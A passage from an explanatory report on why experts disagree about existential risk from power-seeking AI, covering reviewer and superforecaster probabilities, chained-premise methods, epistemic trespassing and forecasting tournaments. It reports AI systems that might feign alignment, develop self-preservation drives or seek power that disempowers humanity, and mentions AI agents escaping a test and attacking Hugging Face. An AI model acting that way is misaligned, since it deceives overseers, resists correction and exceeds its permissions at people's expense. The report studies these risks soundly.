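Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review a draft of the report and give their own probabilities. The questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, described the premises as "imprecisely operationalized claims" and asked only for a loose sense of people's views. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects the answers of the twelve reviewers who agreed to publication. Most of these reviewers worked on risks from AI or were academic philosophers. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters nearly the same questions, and *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their medians after a final round in May 2023.

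| Respondent | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Major harm | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Joseph Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
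| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | No answer | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
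| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Two reviewers don't fit in the table. Nate Soares used fewer premises and got more than 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number "much too low". An anonymous computer scientist gave less than 0.001%, but may have misread the catastrophe premise. The highest total is nearly four million times the lowest. Open Philanthropy chose these people for their comments, so the spread is weak evidence of how common each view is. Rohin Shah also tried the exercise for the Alignment Newsletter before seeing Carlsmith's numbers. He got 3%, later adjusted it to about 4%, and called the difference from 5% tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

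Four of the reviewers (Levinstein, Tarsney, Thorstad and Wallace) are academic philosophers, and their total risk estimates range from 0.00002% to 12%. The three who estimated how likely an AI-run future was to be bad gave similar figures of 80%, 90% and 98%, so most of their disagreement was about other questions. The highest of these figures came from Thorstad, the most sceptical of the four overall.

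Answers on the catastrophe premise vary proportionally less than answers on any other premise in the table. If every reviewer had given it 100%, Aschenbrenner's total would have changed the most in proportion, doubling from 0.5% to about 1%. He thought uncorrected AI systems might have values only subtly different from ours, or even better ones.

The spread comes mostly from the earlier premises. Kokotajlo's and Garfinkel's probabilities imply totals that differ by a factor of about 108. Alignment difficulty contributes a factor of 5, disempowerment 3.2, feasibility 2.6 and major harm 1.8. The remaining two premises together contribute about 1.5. Thorstad's answers on alignment difficulty and disempowerment alone make his total 32,000 times lower than it would be with Carlsmith's 40% for each.

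The reviewers' comments also suggest that they disagreed mainly about facts nobody can check in advance. Aschenbrenner expected people to correct failures with the help of other AI systems. Kokotajlo doubted that suitable warnings would come, or that the world would respond adequately if they did. Soares expected so much incompetence that even a fairly easy alignment problem could defeat us. These are predictions about politics and technology, although each reviewer also had to choose which past failures and successes to use for comparison.

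Definitions account for part of the spread, but it's hard to say how much. Four reviewers raised concerns about terms such as planning, strategic awareness and objectives. Because "strategic awareness" could mean two things, one superforecaster gave two forecasts, which Carlsmith averaged. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that the systems in his report would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by then. Carlsmith accepts that the definitions differ, but he isn't sure the difference justifies such a large gap.

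The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, for a combined 42% compared with his 21%. They were much more optimistic about what would happen next, putting disempowerment at 5%, an eighth of his figure, and catastrophe at 40%, less than half of his. Given the gap on catastrophe, values or definitions may have mattered more for them on that premise than for the other reviewers. Carlsmith regards it as largely "a matter of philosophy/ethics", which made him less willing to defer to them on it.

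Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives 0.2%, although their median total was 1%. This can happen even if everyone multiplies correctly. Suppose three people each answer two questions. The first answers 10% and 90%, the second 90% and 10%, and the third 10% and 10%. The median for each question is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. But the three people's totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median total is 9%.

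### Is the dispute about power-seeking philosophical?

Thorstad gave 0.1% for alignment difficulty, far below the 75% that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave. His 2026 paper shows how an apparently empirical estimate can depend on a philosophical argument. Many people who worry about AI risk accept instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal.

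Thorstad separates three claims within this idea. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will therefore pursue power. Carlsmith's conclusion requires the even stronger claim that they will pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

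An AI system won't necessarily pursue something ruthlessly just because it is useful. This is a philosophical point, and checking it requires no experiments. Whether real AI systems will have competing goals strong enough to restrain them is an empirical question. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

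A chatbot's answer is weak evidence of what a more capable agent would do, because a system may know the right answer and not act on it. Carlsmith also considers that a system might pretend to be better aligned than it is. Thorstad's better evidence is that known cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal are nowhere near the scale his opponents' argument requires. He wrote in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but that incident was also far below that scale.

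### The same forecasts, different answers

The catastrophe premise made little difference among Carlsmith's reviewers, but value judgements can matter much more in a survey. Imagine three researchers who are certain that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive and who agree on what could follow:

- a 2% chance that AI kills everyone within a few years;
- an 18% chance that AI systems permanently take control but treat people well, with no increase in deaths;
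- an 80% chance that humans stay in charge and nothing terrible happens.

Ana thinks a permanent loss of control would be about as bad as extinction. Ben thinks a comfortable life under wise AI rulers would be acceptable. Chloe agrees with Ben, and she also regards AI systems as worthy successors to humanity, so she wouldn't call even human extinction extremely bad.

| Question | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
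|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| AI Impacts: "extremely bad" outcome of HLMI | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| LEAP: AI-related deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Ana's answer to the general question is ten times Ben's, even though they expect the same things to happen. No new evidence about AI would bring their answers closer together unless it changed their views of life under AI rule. The AI Impacts item on "extremely bad" outcomes explicitly requires a value judgement, so Chloe and Ben also answer it differently.

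LEAP's count of deaths removes this disagreement, but it leaves out nine-tenths of what worries Ana. To include her concern without mixing in her values, a survey team could ask about a describable event, such as whether humans will still be able to shut down the most powerful AI systems in 2100, and ask separately how bad losing that ability would be.

Carlsmith did roughly this by giving the catastrophe premise its own probability. He also limited the premise to disempowerment that nobody chose, and said that sharing power with AI might be right if people decided on it with full understanding. That restriction may help explain why most of his reviewers gave it a high probability. AI Impacts' respondents had no such restriction, and nobody knows how many of them think like Ana or like Ben.

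### Does multiplying premises make the risk look too small?

Critics of Carlsmith's method say that a long chain of premises biases the final estimate downward, a problem they call the multiple-stage fallacy. People are often reluctant to assign any premise a probability above 90%. With six premises at 90% each, the combined probability is 53%, and with twelve it is 28%, so an author can lower the result just by splitting the argument into more steps.

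People may also fail to take the earlier premises fully into account. Suppose two premises each have a 50% chance of being true, and they are always either both true or both false. The chance that both are true is 50%, but someone who forgets the connection and multiplies will get 25%.

A third problem, which Carlsmith acknowledges, is that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Multiplying his probabilities therefore gives a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, if each probability is right.

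Soares also objected to the direction of the argument. He thought survival, rather than catastrophe, should be treated as the outcome that requires many conditions to hold. If survival required five conditions, each with an 80% chance of holding, its probability would be only 33%. Lifland similarly wanted more attention to what it would take to win, because he thought focusing on avoiding catastrophe led people to underestimate the risk.

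In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replies that asking a single question has the opposite problem, because people who don't break a claim into parts may overlook how many things must be true for it to hold. A bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and some events do require many conditions.

He also tried the argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. Rewording it in terms of avoiding catastrophe gave about a 95% chance of safety. He admits this was a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

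The reviews give weak evidence that the bias is real. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The gap might instead come from scenarios outside the six premises, since reviewers' overall estimates didn't have to follow from those premises. Either way, the gap is a factor of about 1.5, far too small to explain his disagreement with Garfinkel. A better test would randomly assign people to a six-premise version, a three-premise version or a version about survival, as AI Impacts did when it randomly varied its questions about dates.

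### Asking for the steps

No large survey of AI researchers has yet covered a complete argument in this way. AI Impacts' questions cover the arrival of HLMI and the final outcome but not the steps between, and LEAP's questions start from a given scenario. The closest attempts are the reviews of Carlsmith's report and Good Judgment's project, which together involved only a few dozen people. Usefully, Good Judgment also asked people whether the product of their answers differed from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction.

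Researchers can't work out the probability an expert gives each step from the expert's overall estimate. Growiec and Prettner built a model of p(doom) from four probabilities and fitted it to overall estimates that experts had already stated, but many sets of probabilities fit the same estimate. Even with just two steps, an estimate of 5% could come from 10% for the first and 50% for the second, or the reverse.

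Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both gave a total of about 2%, so they would have appeared to agree in a survey. But Wallace gave only a 10% chance that anyone could build the systems in question by 2070, while the engineer gave 90%. If such systems appeared tomorrow and neither changed any other answer, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% and the engineer's to only 2.5%. The engineer's total is low because he or she gave the major harm premise 10%, compared with Wallace's 95%.

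## Whose expertise applies to a question that spans several fields?

David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave only a 10% chance that anyone could build the systems it describes by 2070. A reader might side with the software engineer among the reviewers, who gave 90%, because engineers usually know more about what people can build. A philosopher's training seems more relevant to whether a future under AI control would be a catastrophe. But the reviewers had to estimate the answers to both questions, and so does a survey respondent who gives a single percentage.

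*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) describes what can go wrong when experts pass judgement on questions outside their field of competence. The chemist Linus Pauling, for example, won two Nobel Prizes and later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers ran studies and found no such effects, he accused them of fraud and careless science.

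Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions. An expert in a field has enough evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Experts can still be wrong. Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken.

Ballantyne calls a question hybridized if answering it well takes evidence or skills from more than one field. For example, the question of what caused the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs involves paleontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Experts can easily trespass on such a question without noticing, because part of it falls within their own field. The AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment is hybridized too, since it concerns politics and values as well as machine learning.

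Ballantyne argues that experts who realize they lack another field's evidence or skills have a reason to lower their confidence, unless they have a good defence. One defence is knowing that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as he thinks is true of astrology. Another is having conclusive evidence from their own field, though it would then be odd that the debate continues. He expects many experts to defend themselves by saying that their skills transfer.

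Experiments suggest that skills transfer well only to similar problems. In one, schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the target's depth changed. In another, historians who didn't specialize in American history interpreted documents about a battle of the American Revolution better than high school students did, but worse than specialists. People can also apply a skill where it doesn't belong. When researchers told middle school students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number.

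A machine-learning researcher's skills probably transfer fairly well to judging whether a safety method works on a current system, but much less well to judging whether rival governments would agree to a treaty.

Ballantyne thinks trespassers should usually either learn the other field or limit their confident answers to questions within their own. They can also give conditional answers, saying what follows if another field establishes some fact. The AI Impacts item on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is conditional, but unhelpfully so, because AI researchers must assume that HLMI will arrive, which is the part closest to their work, and estimate its consequences for humanity, the part furthest from it. A question better suited to them would be what AI systems will be able to do in 2035 if governments don't intervene and investment continues.

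### When outsiders help

Other philosophers think the problem lies elsewhere or is less common. DiPaolo argues in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021) that trespassers abuse the authority that comes with being an expert and neglect how vulnerable novices are to it. If so, a researcher who enters 10% in an anonymous survey does little wrong, and the abuse begins when someone presents that answer to the public as a scientific finding.

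Gerken's *Trespassing Testimony in Scientific Collaboration* (2023) considers scientists who tell collaborators something outside their own expertise. He argues that this can seriously hamper joint work, but doesn't always, and can even help. For example, an AI researcher might tell an economist that her model underestimates how fast companies copy each other, and the economist can check. Ballantyne largely agrees about collaboration. He suspects that people have to trespass on other fields to answer most important questions, and suggests that they never do it alone.

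*Friend or Foe?* (2024) points out that some major scientific discoveries depended on people working outside their own fields. Wegener, who proposed continental drift, was a meteorologist. But people remember the outsiders who were right, so a list of them is weak evidence of how often outsiders are right. Wegener and Pauling both crossed into other fields with confidence, and evidence that other researchers could collect eventually showed which of them was right. No one can yet collect such evidence on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

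Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, argues that experts are entitled to cross into other fields more often than Ballantyne allows. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, also think that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognize. They add that the outsider must know how and to whom to defer, and must take the existing debates very seriously. The AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes, which gives respondents little chance to do this. A Delphi study gives its panelists more of a chance, because they read each other's reasons.

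### Knowing more, reasoning better and talking well

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes two reasons to defer to an expert. Some experts have more information than you do. Others are better at evaluating information, even if they have no more of it. His distinction affects how you should use their probabilities:

- If an expert has all your information and more, adopt her probability: P(claim | she gives it probability x) = x.
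- If she evaluates information better but may lack some of yours, adopt the probability she would give after learning it: P(claim | your evidence E, and her probability given E is x) = x.

Suppose a skilled forecaster who doesn't follow AI news says there is a 1% chance that AI agents will ever escape a test and attack a real company. A reader who knows about the attack on Hugging Face shouldn't adopt the 1%, however good the forecaster is. She should tell the forecaster about the attack and ask again. Conversely, an AI company's researcher may know things about unreleased systems that should change everyone's estimate, but still be poor at turning them into a probability of extinction.

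The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work fluently with the people who do it, which comes from spending a long time among them. Collins had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades without doing any of their research. In a test published in 2006, he and a physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell them apart. Seven were unsure, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

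Answering a question that spans several fields requires people like Collins, who can carry information between them. But if physicists couldn't tell a fluent outsider like him from a colleague, the public has little chance of telling someone who can solve alignment problems from someone who can only talk about them well.

The table applies both distinctions to the groups people most often consult about AI risk. It describes typical members, and some people belong to more than one group.

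| Group | Information others may lack | What they practise evaluating | What most can discuss at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | How systems work and how fast they improve, especially inside companies | Whether a technical result holds up | Politics, ethics and much of alignment research |
| Alignment researchers | How systems behave in tests for deception or unintended goals | Whether a safety method works on a present system | Politics, economics and often computer security |
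| Superforecasters | Little that isn't public | How to turn scattered public evidence into short-range probabilities | How AI systems work |
| Security specialists | How intruders get into real systems, and which defenses fail | Whether a defense would survive a determined attacker | How training shapes an AI system's goals |
| Economists | Data on investment, jobs and the adoption of technology | How firms and workers respond to incentives | Whether anyone could control a very capable system |
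| Philosophers | Past arguments about value, agency and probability | Whether a conclusion follows and what its terms mean | Almost everything technical |

### What can an outsider check?

Most readers belong to none of these groups. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proposes five sources of evidence that laypeople can use to decide which of several rival experts is most credible. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that laypeople use this evidence but argues that it can't help them choose between experts as Goldman hoped, because applying it well takes the expertise they lack.

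One source of evidence about which expert to trust is how well each answers the other's arguments. Books, podcasts and public debates provide plenty of this evidence on AI risk. Levy objects that a well-prepared speaker with a weak case can easily seem more convincing than a genuine expert. The audience at Harvard raised its estimates after an evening with Nate Soares, and a layperson in the room could hardly have known whether the arguments or the delivery caused the change.

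Readers can also consider how far other experts agree. The surveys measure this, but they show a divided field. Levy points out that it is hard to judge whether the experts who agree are independent, since scientists constantly have to rely on each other. For example, a biologist accepts parts of evolutionary theory on trust, and only someone who knows the field can tell when such trust becomes excessive.

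A novice can also look for appraisals by people qualified to identify experts, such as those who award degrees and prizes. These appraisals are easy to find in machine learning, but they don't establish who is an expert on AI risk. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who disagree about the danger, shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks. The award doesn't show that any of them is good at predicting politics or estimating the probability of extinction, and no prize or degree yet certifies that skill.

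Evidence about experts' interests and biases is also plentiful, but money and career concerns can bias people in either direction. Levy gives the example of someone who distrusts one expert because of her financial interests but lacks the expertise to tell whether her rival's interests compromise him less.

Track records, the last of the five, are the most useful here, at least for short-range questions. *Too humble for words* explains that expert judgement tends to be reliable where events quickly and clearly expose wrong predictions, and where people can isolate causes well enough to learn from them. Forecasts about next year's AI systems meet the first condition reasonably well, but forecasts of extinction don't, because nobody would survive to learn that a forecast had been too low.

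Levy concludes that people mostly use these five sources to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the AI companies will probably suspect their critics' motives, and vice versa. A reader can't avoid this tendency entirely, but she can at least avoid trusting any one expert on every question. Levy notes that someone who understands how viruses evolve typically can't judge whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs.

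### Tools or agents

Do AI researchers know the work on AI safety well enough to count as experts on it? *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS conference papers, and about 10% responded. He also invited fellows of the Cambridge program that funded the study, and they make up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

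Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements that Field took from AI experts' objections in earlier interviews. Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

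The clusters describe tendencies, and many people held views from both. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, because someone can think that a risk deserves attention and that the people warning about it most loudly exaggerate it.

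Many respondents knew little of the vocabulary of AI safety. 63% had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence," the idea at the center of Thorstad's paper, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which overstates the gap. By comparison, everyone knew something about machine-learning algorithms.

Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned about the risks. Among those who knew the term scalable oversight, which refers to ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew more about instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. That correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's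 answers, although Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong.

A few safety researchers may account for much of the correlation. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, they averaged 1.57 for the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. Recalculating the correlation without them would show whether it also holds for ordinary AI researchers.

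Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. But people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. In an experiment within his survey, respondents read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three, including an excerpt from Stuart Russell, warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention human-level AI or extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. With about 22 readers per text, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and one excerpt is too little to teach anyone a field. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a short explanation would win the skeptics over.

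Respondents may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. A skeptic may also have ignored the literature because he considers it worthless, much as an astronomer ignores astrology. Ballantyne would ask how he reached that judgment, since dismissing a field is much easier than reliably recognizing a bad one.

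Each side lacks some of the other's knowledge. Field found that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts. When the two sides debate, each may therefore be making claims about a subject the other knows better.

### Inside the companies and outside them

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at length about AI systems that do AI research. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, and most of the researchers came from universities and the leading AI companies. The team had invited 182 people. It found some through papers on the subject or related workshops, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts.

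Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reason was that it would speed up every other danger. Agreement was high, but the team had looked for people who worked on or near the topic, and it didn't ask them for a probability of extinction.

Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Hall's distinction helps to explain why. Company researchers described watching systems improve from the inside and seeing confident objections repeatedly proved false, which gives them information that outsiders lack. The academics' doubts rest more on how they evaluate the evidence, since they remember decades of broken promises from AI researchers. Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment found early signs of a possible acceleration, which gives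 some support to the company researchers on this point.

The interviews also suggest that people in each workplace are rewarded for holding its prevailing view. Company staff said their leaders encourage discussion of AI that improves itself. A PhD student said that an academic who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor described skepticism as part of academic culture and said that people who don't criticize seem to know too little. More skeptical participants said that companies have investors to impress. With pressures like these, agreement among colleagues is weak evidence that each of them has examined the question.

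### The people who had barely thought about it

In 2023, AI Impacts asked survey respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The options ran from "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal". Respondents who chose one of the two lowest options gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as respondents overall.

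AI researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave similar or somewhat higher answers than those who hadn't. This is good evidence that activists didn't skew the survey, but it also means that specialized study seems to have had little effect on the 5% estimate. On climate change, by contrast, the scientists with the most specialized expertise agreed more than other Earth scientists did.

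General knowledge of machine learning might be what matters, and all the respondents have that. Or 5% might be what educated people say when something sounds unlikely but too serious to dismiss. A survey team could test this by asking physicists or chemists the same question. If they also gave 5%, the figure would depend little even on knowledge of machine learning. Equal medians can also hide real differences between groups, because so many people choose round numbers. If 30% of one group and 45% of another answer below 5%, both groups can have a median of exactly 5%.

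Katja Grace says in her FAQ that the survey shows some AI researchers are worried about extinction, which people used to deny. She says this holds whether or not the researchers are good forecasters. She considers their estimates rough, and thinks they are often a stronger reason for urgent, more dedicated analysis of the problem than for acting on the exact figures.

### Who chooses to study the danger?

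AI safety researchers have analyzed the risk, but people who already fear AI are more likely to enter the field, and this could raise its average estimate a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 10,000 computer science graduates put the risk at 20% and the other 9,500 put it at 2%. If one in five of the worried graduates and one in 200 of the others go into safety research, the field gains 100 worried recruits and about 48 others. Before they start work, these recruits' average estimate is about 14%, compared with 2.9% for all the graduates.

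Direct evidence of this effect's size in AI safety is hard to find. The closest evidence in the interviews by Field and colleagues is a remark by company researchers that "deep believers" often leave academia for the leading companies. That remark is as much about belief in rapid progress as about belief in danger.

A belief can be true even if it led people to choose their field. Oncologists may choose theirs because they think cancer is serious, and they are right. But oncologists who overestimate how deadly a tumor is will see more patients survive than they expected, while safety researchers who overestimate the chance of extinction will see nothing that clearly corrects them.

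Research programs could measure the effect by recording people's estimates when they join and again a few years later, even if they have left. If studying the subject is informative, the estimates of those who joined skeptical and those who joined worried should converge. Pressure from colleagues could also make estimates converge, so it would help to ask people which findings changed their minds.

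Until someone does this, neither general AI researchers nor safety researchers can give an estimate of the whole risk that a reader should simply adopt. Each part of the question has experts better suited to it and its own way of checking them. The table uses the five kinds of component from Carlsmith's premises and splits the empirical ones by subject.

| Component | Relevant expertise | How to check it |
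|---|---|---|
| **Empirical, checkable soon:** what AI systems will be able to do in the next few years | Machine-learning researchers, especially at leading companies, and forecasters who have their information | Compare their dated predictions with what happened |
| **Empirical, checkable soon:** whether safety measures work on present systems | Alignment researchers and security specialists | Let independent teams repeat the tests and try to defeat the measures |
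| **Empirical, checkable soon:** whether companies will build and rely on autonomous systems | Economists and people who buy or sell such systems | Compare their forecasts of investment and adoption with later data |
| **Empirical, not checkable in advance:** whether safety methods will work on far more capable systems | Alignment researchers, with no proven experts | See whether they can predict how the next generation of systems will fail |
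| **Empirical, not checkable in advance:** whether people could stop a system that escaped control | Security specialists, political scientists and historians | Look at their record on smaller incidents and crises, which may not carry over |
| **Conceptual:** what counts as disempowerment, or as AI causing it | Philosophers, with the specialists who use the terms | See whether different people who apply the definition classify the same cases alike |
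| **Evaluative:** how bad a future under AI control would be | Philosophers for the arguments, but no group with settled authority over the answer | Test the arguments for consistency and see how well they answer objections |
| **Epistemic:** how to reach a probability without past cases | Superforecasters, statisticians and philosophers who study probability | Measure their accuracy on questions that events have settled, which may not carry over to extinction |

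## How well do AI researchers and trained forecasters predict?

We need many forecasts and their outcomes to judge a forecaster, because a single outcome can't show whether a 70% forecast was right. If she is well calibrated, about 70% of the events she gave a 70% chance will have happened, and likewise for other probabilities.

A well-calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. Suppose AI systems reach seven of ten milestones on time. Someone who gave every milestone 70% was perfectly calibrated but had no idea which seven it would be. Researchers therefore often use the Brier score, which also depends on how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones. They count an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, then average the squared errors:

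Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster gets 0, and the worst possible score is 1.

| Forecasts for the ten milestones | Squared error on each of the seven reached | Squared error on each of the three missed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for all | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% for all | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% for the seven, 20% for the three | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.019 |

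The last forecaster was a little underconfident, since everything she put at 90% happened and nothing she put at 20% did, but her score is by far the best.

Forecasters can't expect to improve their Brier scores by misreporting what they think. If someone believes the probability is p and reports q, her expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. The same is true of the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, and anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score.

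### Political experts and superforecasters

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on two decades of forecasts by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible answers, such as more, less or about the same. As a group, the experts did worse than they would have by giving each answer an equal chance, and simple statistical rules that extended past trends beat them easily. Knowing a region well gave them little advantage over experts on other regions. The experts who explained everything with one big idea did worst, especially on long-range questions in their own specialty.

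Some people do forecast well. Starting in 2011, Tetlock and his colleagues entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting competition run by a U.S. intelligence research agency. The top 2% each year were called superforecasters, and most of them stayed near the top the following year, which luck alone wouldn't explain.

Trained forecasters' record comes mostly from questions that were settled within about a year, on subjects with plenty of history, such as elections and wars. Extinction by 2100 differs on both counts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-term proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

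### The tournament of 2022

Karger and Tetlock nevertheless helped to run such a tournament, with changes meant to address these problems. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) lasted from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, moved into mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout.

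The Forecasting Research Institute, which organized the tournament, could reward accuracy on questions with early deadlines. For dates after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer and earned more the closer they came. This encourages accuracy only if careful thought brings people closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess each other's answers. The institute also gave prizes for good written arguments.

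Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives these median forecasts for AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces the human population below 5,000 | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

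The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Their median for 2030 was 200 times as high, so the two groups disagreed most, in proportional terms, about the near future. Team members who doubted the risk argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. Worried participants replied that there are many ways to kill people and that an AI might need to succeed only once.

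Both groups still gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks.

Four months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. A more charitable explanation for the forecasts is that people who think only superhuman systems would be dangerous have no reason to forecast anything extreme for the next two years.

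The format may explain some of the stubbornness. In the comments on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, several participants describe slow written exchanges with a dozen or so mostly anonymous teammates. One recalls that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another commenter points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

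The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% figure therefore can't be taken to represent AI researchers in general, and with only 29 answers, it is a rough estimate even for the kind of expert who takes part.

People who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, called reciprocal scoring, and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five. This would favor the low estimates if people who score well on it also make more accurate long-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether they do. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting each other. They are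 a small community whose members had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

### What had happened by 2025

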